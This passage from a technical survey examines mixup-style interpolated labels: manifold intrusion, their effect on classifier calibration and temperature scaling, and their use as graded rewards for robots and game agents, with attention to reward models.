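Manifold intrusion is a more serious error. When the blended 1 and 5 looks like an 8, its label contradicts the labels of the real 8s in the training data. A network can't give the same image two different labels, so it has to fit at least one of them badly. Guo and colleagues prove that this conflict arises wherever blends of two categories coincide with real examples.

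Mixup can give a blended point the wrong label. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) uses the points 0 to 9, labelled as even or odd. An equal blend of 0 and 2 is 1, which is odd, but its interpolated label is "even" because both endpoints are even. A small network trained with mixup failed to fit the ten original points, though ordinary training did not fit them perfectly either.

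Some of the same trouble occurred with real images. With its default settings, mixup raised the error rate on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tested, for instance from 53.0% to 54.9% on a reduced-size version of ImageNet. They suspect intrusion, although too much smoothing of any kind could have the same effect. Their remedy, AdaMixUp, adds a network trained to distinguish blends from real images and learns to choose mixing weights for which that network succeeds. AdaMixUp lowered the error rate on all eight datasets.

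AdaMixUp's remedy is unsuited to grading because it avoids conflicts by keeping blends recognisably artificial, while a reward model needs to train on examples that resemble real answers. If a blend reads like a real answer, the developer should keep it and correct its grade. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes a more suitable method, which is to blend examples that are already close together, leaving less room for an unrelated example between them.

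### From categories to quality

All of these experiments concern which objects or digits are in a picture, and nobody rated quality. The S-curve for small photographs therefore gives no estimate of how an answer's quality changes with λ, even though robots' performance can follow a similar curve as noise in their actions increases. An answer's quality depends a lot on how its parts work together.

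Splicing two correct instructions can produce a wrong one, which is a simple equivalent of intrusion. Suppose a patient can safely take 50 mg of a drug twice a day or 100 mg once a day. Splicing these instructions can produce "100 mg twice a day", which reads like ordinary advice but doubles the daily dose. Both endpoints are correct and have the label 1, so the interpolated label is also 1 for any λ.

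The single false step that ruins a proof can be hard to spot, as in this well-known argument that 2 = 1:

1. Let a = b, with neither equal to zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Replace a with b: 2b = b.
7. Divide by b: 2 = 1.

Step 5 divides by zero because a = b. The other six steps are valid, so a label based on the share of valid steps would be 6/7, or about 0.86. But for someone who needs to rely on the result, quality stays at 0 until λ reaches 1.

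A teacher might give partial credit, but λ would be a poor guide to that too. A ten-step proof with one wrong step is labeled 0.9 wherever the error falls, even though an error in the last step leaves nine steps that a student can build on and an error in the second may leave only one.

Programs often behave the same way. Suppose a shop's program has four parts, which open the sales file, read the prices, add them up and print the total. A broken version has a fault in every part. Replacing the faulty parts one at a time gives labels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the shop gets a correct total only after all four have been replaced.

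Even the order of the grades can be wrong. The version labelled 0.25, in which only the printing works, may stop with an error when it tries to open the file, so the shop knows something is wrong. The version labelled 0.75, in which only the addition is faulty, prints a wrong total that the shop may put in its accounts, which could do more damage.

Proportional grades are plausible when each part adds to quality independently. Suppose two answers name the capitals of the same ten countries. The good one gets all ten right and has the label 1, and the bad one gets four right and has the label 0.4. A blend that takes five capitals from each has the interpolated label

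0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

If the developer picks the five countries at random, the blend will have seven correct capitals on average, which matches the label. A single blend can have anywhere from five to nine, depending on which countries came from the bad answer. These random errors in individual labels harm a reward model far less than a systematic error would.

This works because each item adds the same amount to the list's quality. It would not work for a list of ten drugs that a patient must avoid, if nine would cause a rash and the tenth would be fatal, because leaving out any one of them gives the same label of 0.9.

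## Does mixup make a model's probabilities trustworthy?

Researchers can check a classifier's probabilities on ordinary photographs by counting how many of its labels are right, even though nobody knows the true grade of a blend. If a network labels 1,000 photographs with a confidence of 0.7 each, about 700 of the labels should be right. Researchers have run this check on mixup since 2019. The early results are the best evidence that interpolated labels can teach a network accurate values between 0 and 1, but later results are less favourable.

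### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top category. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a network makes ten predictions.

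| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| High confidence | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.20, or 20%. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated network.

ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. This network is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the high one. *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses a signed measure, average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.78 − 0.70 = +0.08. The positive value means the network is overconfident on average, but it is small because the two errors partly cancel. Mixup lowers confidence, so it helps an overconfident network and harms one whose confidence was already low enough.

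### The first results

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on five image collections, including ImageNet, and on three collections of short texts, where they blended the word embeddings. Networks trained without mixup grew overconfident late in training, as their confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Mixup generally kept confidence closer to accuracy. These are the ECEs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100.

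| | No mixup | Moderate mixup | Mixup, α = 1 | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1.9% (α = 0.4) | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 3.5% (α = 0.5) | 9.1% | 6.6% |

The improvement is modest and depends on α, which worked best between 0.2 and 0.4 in the experiments. At α = 1, which makes all mixing weights equally likely, the calibration error was about four times the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice on CIFAR-100, because the mixup network had become underconfident.

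Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the blended images or the softened labels were responsible by blending images as usual but giving each blend the plain label of the image that contributed more. The calibration benefit disappeared, so the soft labels are necessary, but they don't seem to be sufficient. Label smoothing, which moves a small fixed share of each label to the other categories and leaves the images unchanged, usually helped in this study, but less than mixup did. In the table, however, it did worse than no treatment.

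Mixup also made networks less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on one collection of photographs, then tested it on pictures from categories absent from its training data and on images of random noise. They used AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, to measure how well confidence separated the two groups. Mixup raised AUROC from 81% to 83% for unseen categories and from 73% to 96% for noise.

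Long training could undo these gains, since a network that trains long enough may fit the wrong labels that some blends carry. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data, five times their usual number, and saw no upward trend in calibration error. With the usual training length, blending hidden states instead of pixels gave worse calibration than ordinary mixup in three of four comparisons. Ten times as much training, on a different schedule, improved calibration in three of the four networks and worsened it in the other. This evidence doesn't support a general warning that long training harms calibration, though wrong labels can still harm accuracy on new data.

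### Why scarce data favour mixup

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, explain the early successes with a model simple enough to solve. The data form two round clouds of points with spread s, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. A classifier estimates θ by averaging the training points, after flipping the sign of those from the second cloud. It then gives a new point x the probability

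P(first cloud) = σ(2 θ̂·x / s²),

where θ̂ is the estimate and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The longer θ̂ is, the more extreme the probabilities are.

With n training points and p coordinates, the squared length of θ̂ is about ‖θ‖² + s²p/n, where the second term is noise. If ‖θ‖ = s = 1 and p = n, the squared length is about 2 instead of 1, and the number inside σ is twice as large as it should be. The model then assigns a probability of 88% to a point that belongs to the first cloud 73% of the time.

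Mixup multiplies the estimate by roughly (α + 1) / (2α + 1), which is 2/3 at α = 1. This lowers the stated probability from 88% to 79%, much closer to the correct 73%. If the developer has vastly more data, the noise term vanishes and the ordinary classifier gives the correct 73%. Mixup still multiplies the estimate by 2/3, which lowers the stated probability to 66%.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove the general version of both cases. Some mixing distribution lowers ECE when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, but any fixed one raises it when there are few enough parameters relative to examples. They also find larger benefits for wider and deeper networks on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts. Reward models built on large language models have far more parameters than training pairs, which would put them in the range where mixup can lower ECE, although a two-cloud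 classifier is very different from a language model.

### Mixup as shrinkage

In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) give a general explanation for the loss of confidence. They rewrite each blend as a real example pulled towards the dataset average, plus noise.

Call the endpoint with the larger share the main one, and its share w, which lies between 0.5 and 1. At α = 1 the average of w is 0.75. The other endpoint is a random example, so on average it equals the dataset's mean. Averaged over partners and weights, the blends made from a main example (x, y) therefore lie at

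x′ = x̄ + w̄(x − x̄)

y′ = ȳ + w̄(y − ȳ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the mean input and label and w̄ is the average of w. Individual blends deviate from this point because w varies and no partner is exactly average. The deviations average to zero, so they act as noise on the input and label together.

Suppose half of the examples are good, with the label 1, and half are bad, with the label 0, so the mean label is 0.5. At α = 1, both labels move toward that mean, the good one to 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 and the bad one to 0.125. The inputs also move toward their average, so the network learns to output 0.875 for a good example that has moved a quarter of the way there. When the network is used, it receives examples that have not been moved.

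Carratino and colleagues remove this mismatch by shrinking each test input in the same way and stretching the output back:

prediction = ȳ + (f(x′) − ȳ) / w̄.

An output of 0.875 becomes 0.5 + 0.375 / 0.75 = 1. This correction undoes the shrinkage but not the effects of the noise, which discourages the network from changing its output abruptly between examples. A linear model fitted by least squares needs no correction, because it extends its straight line from the shrunken examples to the real ones. Mixup has no effect on such a model, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a linear score layer.

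For a classifier with equally common categories, the stretching step is a form of temperature scaling, which divides the numbers that go into the softmax by a constant T, the temperature. With two categories, T = 2 turns a probability of 90% into 75%, and T = 0.75 turns it into 95%. Developers normally choose T by trying values on held-out examples after training. Carratino and colleagues instead set T = w̄, which they get from α.

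On ImageNet with α = 0.5, their correction cut ECE from 7.1% to 2.8% and slightly raised accuracy. At α = 0.25, where there is less shrinkage to undo, ECE rose from 2.4% to 2.9%. The correction also worsened calibration on images unlike the training data. On artificially corrupted ImageNet images, ECE rose from 7.9% to 11.0% at α = 0.5. Networks are usually too confident on unfamiliar images, and the shrinkage had been reducing that overconfidence.

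### Underconfidence adds up

Averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble) also lowers confidence. Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each with 80% confidence, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, their average confidence is 50%, which is correct. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, but their average confidence is still 80%. The average is therefore underconfident, even though each adviser is well calibrated.

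Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that averaging lowers confidence in this way whenever the networks' predictions differ, and that larger differences lower it more. This often helps ordinary networks, because they start out overconfident. Networks trained with mixup were typically underconfident already, so averaging them can worsen calibration. With one method of building ensembles, ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from an average of 4.9% for single networks to 9.1% for the ensemble. Wen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about mixup and ensembles in 2020.

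Rahaman and Thiery's remedy is to average the networks' predictions and then fit one temperature to the result. On small training sets, this roughly halved the ECE of standard ensembles. Correcting each network before averaging works less well because averaging lowers confidence again.

### What remains after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so a fair comparison should include it for networks trained both with and without mixup. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, made this comparison on four image datasets, with four network sizes and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in about 60% of cases before scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% after it. They concluded that mixup usually makes a network's probabilities harder to correct after training.

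Their largest network shows the pattern on CIFAR-100, along with an exception.

| Training | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 2.42% |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 5.59% | 1.67% |
| Mixup, α = 0.5 | 3.85% | 2.57% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 7.55% | 3.52% |

Very light mixing kept its advantage on this collection for all four networks, though it lost on most of the others. Mixing this light would give a grader few intermediate examples. The damage after scaling was also more common in larger networks, which gain the most from mixup before scaling.

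To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of mixup separately. Networks trained only on the shrunken data, or on real images with blended labels, had the worst calibration after scaling. Networks trained on blended images with plain labels did better than ordinary ones on three of the four collections. The soft labels therefore make the network hard to correct, even though Thulasidasan and colleagues had found them necessary for mixup's benefit before correction. The two results are consistent because soft labels lower confidence on all predictions, which a single temperature can do just as well, but also erase differences that temperature scaling relies on.

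For a broad class of data distributions, temperature scaling leaves an ordinarily trained model no better calibrated than a random one, while a model trained with a generalised form of mixup is reasonably well calibrated. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that common image datasets do not usually behave this way.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested something closer to ranking, namely whether a network is more confident in its correct predictions than in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random mistake 90.8% of the time with ordinary training and 86.9% with mixup. Mixup lowered this figure by about two points for each of three other networks. Mixup did better on a related measure: with a confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct predictions, 41% of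 the mistakes also passed, compared with 45% for ordinary training. On balance, though, mixup made confidence a poorer guide to which predictions to trust, harming their ranking as well as their calibration.

### Three repairs

Wang and colleagues' own repair keeps the blended images and does away with the blended labels. They mix the same two images twice, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, and assume that the network's outputs blend in the same proportions:

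output₁ = λ₁a + (1 − λ₁)b

output₂ = λ₂a + (1 − λ₂)b.

Solving these two equations gives a and b, the outputs for the unblended images, which training compares with the plain labels. For instance, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.3 and the outputs are also 0.8 and 0.3, then a = 1 and b = 0. The method improved on mixup in accuracy and in calibration after scaling. It relies on the straight-line assumption, and the network never has to match an intermediate target.

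Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, start from the objection that a blend's label may not describe the blend. They train on plain labels for real images and use the mixing weights only for their order. One version of the method adds the penalty

max(0, confidence in the blend − confidence in the original + margin),

which is zero once the original leads by the chosen margin. Another version takes several blends and penalises pairs in which the blend with the larger λ gets the lower confidence.

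This rule works only for λ of at least 0.5. A blend of 90% dog and 10% cat should get high confidence, as a dog, even though the cat's share is small. A reward model wouldn't have this problem, because its score should rise all the way from the bad endpoint to the good one. However, RankMixup doesn't constrain the spacing between scores, so the lopsided scores in the earlier example would satisfy its ordering rule. It still assumes the order is right, which may not be true, as with the broken sales program.

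Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, also use ordered blends. They make several from each pair, so the network trains on a graded series between the same two endpoints. They keep the interpolated labels and report better calibration than with single blends. A series is attractive for a grader because only the mixing weight varies within it.

Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, change which blends to make. They prove a lower bound on the chance that a blend's label is wrong:

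P(wrong label) ≥ min(λ, 1 − λ) × (distance between the two categories) / (width of the data space).

The risk is greatest for even blends of distant examples. In an experiment, mixing only the closer half of the possible pairs gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant half. Throwing away pairs reduces variety, so their method keeps all of them and draws λ from Beta(τ, τ), with a separate τ for each pair:

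τ = τ_max × exp(−(d − 1) / (2τ_std²)).

Here d is the pair's squared distance divided by the batch average. At the usual settings, τ_max = 1 and τ_std = 0.25, an average pair (d = 1) gets τ = 1. A pair with d = 0.8 gets τ of about 5, so its mixing weights cluster around one half. A pair with d = 1.2 gets about 0.2, so most of its blends are nearly identical to one of the two original examples.

Bouniot and colleagues compared the methods on a 101-layer network. Each cell gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

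| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.30% → 0.58% | 14.33% → 1.82% | 4.03% → 1.62% |
| Mixup | 2.20% → 1.47% | 5.77% → 2.58% | 5.49% → 1.93% |
| Two blends, plain labels | 2.30% → 0.93% | 9.55% → 2.39% | 7.86% → 1.52% |
| RankMixup | 2.87% → 0.70% | 11.69% → 2.12% | 13.85% → 1.48% |
| Distance-dependent mixing | 2.20% → 0.47% | 2.23% → 1.11% | 3.04% → 1.06% |

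In the table, mixup is worse than ordinary training on all three collections after scaling, which confirms Wang and colleagues' finding. RankMixup and the method with plain labels improve on mixup after scaling, but each beats ordinary training only on Tiny-ImageNet. Distance-dependent mixing is the only method that beats ordinary training on all three, though its inventors ran the comparison.

That method would be awkward for grading. For tasks with numerical targets, Bouniot and colleagues measure distance between labels instead of images. Suppose a developer applies this to random pairs from a dataset in which half the answers are good (label 1) and half are bad (label 0). A good–bad pair has a squared distance of 1 and the average over all pairs is 0.5, so d = 2 and τ = e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Almost every λ for these pairs would be practically 0 or 1, so the dataset would contain hardly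 any intermediate grades. Measuring distance between embeddings avoids this extreme, but still blends similar answers more than dissimilar ones. Similar answers are safer to blend, but they may differ little in quality.

### Where the question stands

Recent work treats mixup as useful for overconfident networks but unreliable as a general fix. *ADC-RANet* uses it on an image classifier that can stop early once it is confident enough, because the classifier is overconfident at every stopping point. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses blended examples to train a small network to imitate a larger one. When the larger network was accurate but overconfident, the smaller one kept its accuracy and was better calibrated. When the larger network was already well calibrated, the smaller one mostly matched it. Valdenegro-Toro's university course text, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), lists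 mixup among the standard calibration methods, along with temperature scaling.

Other studies focus on mixup's failures. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported that mixup can degrade calibration, and *SAMix* (2025) builds on that result for networks that learn one task after another. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) again finds that calibration is highly sensitive to α and trades off against accuracy. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) combines mixup with training to withstand small worst-case changes in the data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this cut the ECE of a noisy variant of mixup from 20.8% to 7.8% and barely changed accuracy.

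Researchers are also studying which pairs to mix and how to make the blends more realistic. *CalibrateMix* (2025) selects pairs when most of the training data are unlabeled, and reports better calibration than with random pairs. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that pixel blends are too unlike real pictures for the calibration learned from them to carry over. It proposes generating images that show a complete object but mix the meanings of two categories. The closest equivalent for text is LINDA, the model that writes an intermediate sentence.

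### What carries over to a reward model

All of these studies judged probabilities on real examples that belong to definite categories. A photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, so a developer can check a probability of 0.7 by counting how many of the photographs given that probability show cats. A degree of quality doesn't correspond to a frequency in this way. If every reader finds one answer mediocre, while half the readers find another excellent and the other half find it useless, a score of 0.5 could describe either answer. ECE can test the score if it means the share of readers who accept an answer, but if it means a degree of quality, the developer needs real answers with trusted grades.

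Reward models do produce one ordinary probability, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another. A developer can calculate ECE by comparing these probabilities with judges' choices. If the model is overconfident, the developer can apply temperature scaling directly, dividing every score by T. With T = 2, a lead of 2 becomes 1, and the predicted probability drops from 88% to 73%. The order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. Since temperature scaling needs no blends, better calibrated preferences are a weak reason to train on them. Any case for interpolated grades has to rest on order and spacing, which ECE doesn't measure.

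The repairs to mixup are also of limited use for reward models. Wang and colleagues improved calibration by removing the interpolated labels, but a reward model is supposed to learn those labels. Removing them leaves good and bad examples with none in between, and keeping only the labels' order doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be.

The shrinkage result carries over to reward models, with a qualification. If mixup pulled every score towards the average by the same factor, the scores would keep their order and relative spacing, and the developer could stretch them back, although a narrower spread may matter in later training. But in Carratino and colleagues' experiments, stretching made calibration worse on corrupted images, and a policy in training gradually produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A correction fitted to the original answers may therefore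 make the reward model overconfident about the new ones, so the developer should refit the correction on judged answers from the current policy.

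## Have interpolated grades worked as rewards for robots and game agents?

Robotics offers a more practical test of interpolated grades than calibration does, because it is easy to see whether a robot trained on them finishes its task. Researchers have produced such grades by averaging camera images, mixing random actions into a policy's behaviour, and labelling video frames by elapsed time. The trained policies often improved, but few of the experiments show how much of the improvement came from the grades.

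### Blended camera images

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else teaches a robot little at first, because the robot almost never succeeds. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces VICE-RAQ, a method designed to give a reward that rises as the robot gets closer to its goal. It starts from photographs of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster. A classifier learns to tell these goal images from images the robot's camera records during practice, and its output determines the robot's reward. At regular intervals, the system shows a person the practice image with the highest score and asks whether the task is complete. If the person says yes, the system adds the image to the goal images.

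A classifier trained this way tends to jump from failure to success with little in between, which brings back the original problem, so Singh and colleagues added mixup with α = 1. Because goal images are labelled 1 and practice images 0, mixup here is the plain grading scheme applied to a working reward model.

VICE-RAQ succeeded in every trial of three tasks on a real robot after 90 minutes to four hours of practice and 25 to 75 answers from a person. The other columns show the results without some of its parts.

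| Task | VICE-RAQ | Without practice images as failures | Without questions to a person | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

These comparisons vary the source of the training images and don't isolate the effect of mixup, so the 100% can't be credited to mixup alone. Singh and colleagues compared results with and without mixup only in simulation, while choosing their settings. Mixup greatly improved the robot's performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened it at pushing a mug. The researchers write that mixup made the reward smoother, but the appendix they cite for this reports only how well the policies performed.

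The intermediate scores may also have been inaccurate. An even blend of an image of a mug at its starting point and an image of the mug on the coaster shows two faint mugs, while a robot that has pushed the mug halfway sees one solid mug between the two places. The blend is labelled 0.5, but the real halfway image is labelled 0 because VICE-RAQ treats every practice image as a failure. If the classifier gives partial credit for a mug that is halfway there, it is generalising from the blended images despite the real image's label of 0.

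The spacing between grades changes again when the classifier's output becomes a reward. In the version that uses only a person's answers, the reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of success. If the classifier reproduced λ perfectly, a step from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the reward by 0.69, while a step from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by only 0.12.

*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) later used mixup as well. The paper points out that a very accurate classifier gives a robot almost no reward early in training. To soften the classifier, the researchers combined mixup with a technique that limits how sharply a network's output can change. Their robot's success rate at hanging a cloth on a hook rose from 26% after imitating demonstrations to 62% after practising by itself. Their tests of individual components all kept mixup on, so they don't show how much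 it contributed.

### Blended experience in games

An experiment on video games does separate the effect of averaging labels from the effect of averaging images. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020), Wang, Kang and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of a game and tested them on new levels. Their method, mixreg, takes a weighted average of two frames, usually from different levels, and of their training signals. A signal may be a reward or a value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from that position. The comparison method averages the frames in the same way but copies the signal from the frame with the larger weight.

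Across six games, agents trained with mixreg did much better on new levels than agents trained the ordinary way. In some of the games, blending the frames without interpolating the labels gave no improvement, so the interpolated labels contributed to the gain. This agrees with the result for classifiers, which lost the calibration benefit when the blends had plain labels.

Wang, Kang and colleagues also found that the agent's estimated values changed more smoothly when they blended the signals as well as the frames. They blended three frames from unseen levels in many proportions and plotted the estimated value of each blend. Because mixreg trains the agent's estimates to change in a straight line across blends, the plots confirm that the training took effect, but not that the values of real positions were correct. The higher scores on new levels are better evidence of a benefit, though they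 measure how well the agent plays, and a smoother estimate can improve play without being more accurate. The game also supplied the true rewards throughout, so the agent never depended on a reward model that had learned its intermediate grades from blends.

To keep blends realistic, *Continuous Transition* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) blends only neighbouring moments of the same run, using measurements such as position and speed instead of images. If a simulated robot's leg is at 30° in one step and 32° in the next, the blend puts it at 31°, a position the leg passes through. The reward for the blend is the weighted average of the two steps' rewards.

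Even neighbouring moments can give an impossible blend, for example when a foot hits the ground between them. Lin and colleagues guard against this by training a second network to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. They compare its error on a blend with its errors on the two real moments. If the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, they draw mixing weights closer to 0 or 1 to keep the blends nearer to real data.

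After 200,000 steps of practice, SAC, a standard learning algorithm, scored an average of 8,218 with the method and 5,512 without it on a simulated running robot, and 2,767 versus 1,029 on a four-legged one. Scores also rose on the other two robots tested. Each average covers only four runs, but the gains on the first two robots are much larger than the variation between runs. The method helps the algorithm learn more from scarce data, but it does little to supply grades between good and bad, because neighbouring moments usually have almost the same reward already.

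### Mixing random actions into behaviour

Blending actions avoids unrealistic images, because a simulator plays out whatever the robot does. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) used this idea in D-REX, a method introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They first train a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, then run it repeatedly, each time replacing a fixed share of its actions, ε, with random ones. In Atari games they used shares of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The endpoints are the imitating policy and purely random behaviour, and the mixing weight is λ = 1 − ε.

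D-REX uses λ only to rank runs, counting a run with less noise as better than one with more. A reward model learns from pairs of ranked runs with the Bradley–Terry loss, where a run's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. This ranking is fairly safe to assume as long as the imitating policy is better than a random one. The hope is that a model trained to score mediocre runs above terrible ones, and decent runs above mediocre ones, will also give a higher score to a run that is better than any demonstration. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, policies trained with this reward could substantially outperform the demonstrator.

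Ranking the noise levels doesn't show how much performance drops between them, and a straight line would be a poor guess. Suppose a walking robot recovers as long as no more than five of its last ten actions were random. If 25% of its actions are random, a given set of ten has a 98% chance of being safe. The chance falls to 62% at 50% random actions and 8% at 75%. The labels λ for these three noise levels would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A little noise barely affects the robot, and extra noise makes no difference once it has fallen over. Performance therefore follows an S-curve, as people's estimates of blended photographs do, but for a different reason.

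Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) measured this curve instead of assuming a line, in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. They learn a rough reward from the demonstrations, add different amounts of noise to the resulting policy, and score the noisy runs with the rough reward. They then fit an S-curve to the scores,

score(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − ε₀))) + y₀,

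where ε₀ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, k sets its direction and steepness, and c and y₀ set its height. Finally, they train a new reward model so that its total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level.

The new model's scores correlated with the true reward at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods. Policies trained on it scored about 200% higher than the demonstrations and about 90% higher than policies from earlier methods. A real robot arm trained this way returned table-tennis balls 32% faster than the demonstrations, with 40% more topspin. Correcting the shape of the scale therefore seems worthwhile, although the new model also differs from D-REX in where its rough reward comes from and in how it learns.

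The correction fits one curve to many runs, which smooths out random errors in their rough-reward scores. But if the rough reward consistently overrates some kind of bad run, the curve will too. A run can also be bad without being noisy. A reward model that has learned to penalise jerky movements would give a high score to a robot that smoothly carries the wrong object to the shelf.

### Elapsed time as a grade

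The developers of many reward models for robots take a video of a successful attempt and give frame t of T the grade t/T, so the grades rise in equal steps to 1 at the end. This is interpolation in time, with λ = t/T, and it doesn't mix anything. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call using temporal order the most common fully automatic way to get such labels. They add that it assumes progress is closely enough related to time.

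Time labels are useful to compare with blends because every frame is real. When a reward model trained on blended images gives a bad score, the cause could be either the label or the unnatural image. With real video frames, the possible causes are the labels and any situations missing from the videos.

An interpolated grade can be badly wrong even in a successful attempt. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to put a cup on a shelf. It picks up the cup after 4 seconds, drops it after 8, picks it up again after 16 and places it on the shelf after 20. The two pick-ups leave the robot in the same position, but the first gets a grade of 0.2 and the second gets 0.8. A model trained on both frames with squared error would minimize its error by predicting 0.5, which is wrong for at least one of them under any definition of progress. The grade also rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the robot is only recovering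 from the drop.

Failed attempts are harder to grade, because the last frame shouldn't get a 1 and nothing determines the grades of the earlier frames. Developers often leave these attempts out or grade every frame 0. If they leave them out, the model sees only videos in which later frames get higher grades. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yuheng* that models then learn shortcuts, such as relying on the arm's movement or the video's length, and predict rising progress even when the robot is stuck.

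Such errors directly affect what a policy learns. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use predicted progress p as follows:

reward at step t = task reward + γp(t + 1) − p(t),

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the prediction goes from 0.40 to 0.45 while the cup is falling, the robot earns almost 0.05 for dropping it. A correct prediction, perhaps a fall from 0.40 to 0.10, would cost it about 0.3.

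The usual test can hide all this, because it checks whether predicted progress rises with time over successful videos, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a nearly perfect result. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested their model against time labels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its average error was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the general-purpose model it started from. If the eleven labels were equally common in the test, always answering 0.5 would have given a lower average error, 0.27, but put slightly fewer answers within 0.2 of the label, 45% compared with the model's 51%.

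Policies trained on these rewards still improved, in simulation and on four tasks with real robots. A reward can therefore be useful even when it agrees only weakly with time labels. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward tracks progress faithfully.

### Showing the model failures

ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, corrects time labels by playing parts of successful videos backwards. If a robot carries a cup from a table to a shelf, the reversed video shows the cup going back to the table, and the grades fall. Reversing the clips requires no new recordings and means that later frames no longer always get higher grades.

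But reversed videos are synthetic, so the problem of unreal inputs returns. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that reversal can produce physically impossible sequences. In a reversed video, for example, a cup glides back into place in the robot's grip instead of tumbling and rolling away as a dropped cup would. Nie and colleagues add that a reversed video can't show any state that was missing from the original, such as a cup lying on its side.

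*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines time labels with comparisons of whole attempts. Its model, built on a general-purpose model for images and text, learns to estimate progress within successful videos and to judge which of two videos shows the task done better. The comparisons pair a success with a real failure, a video with its reversed version, or a video with one of a different task. Failures don't need their own grades for this, because it is enough to know that they are worse than a success. The full dataset holds over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot.

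Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model to see what each part added, and tested them on robots and scenes absent from the training data. Agreement with time is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. Ranking of attempts is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model ranks all failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly, and −1 if it reverses the order completely.

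| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

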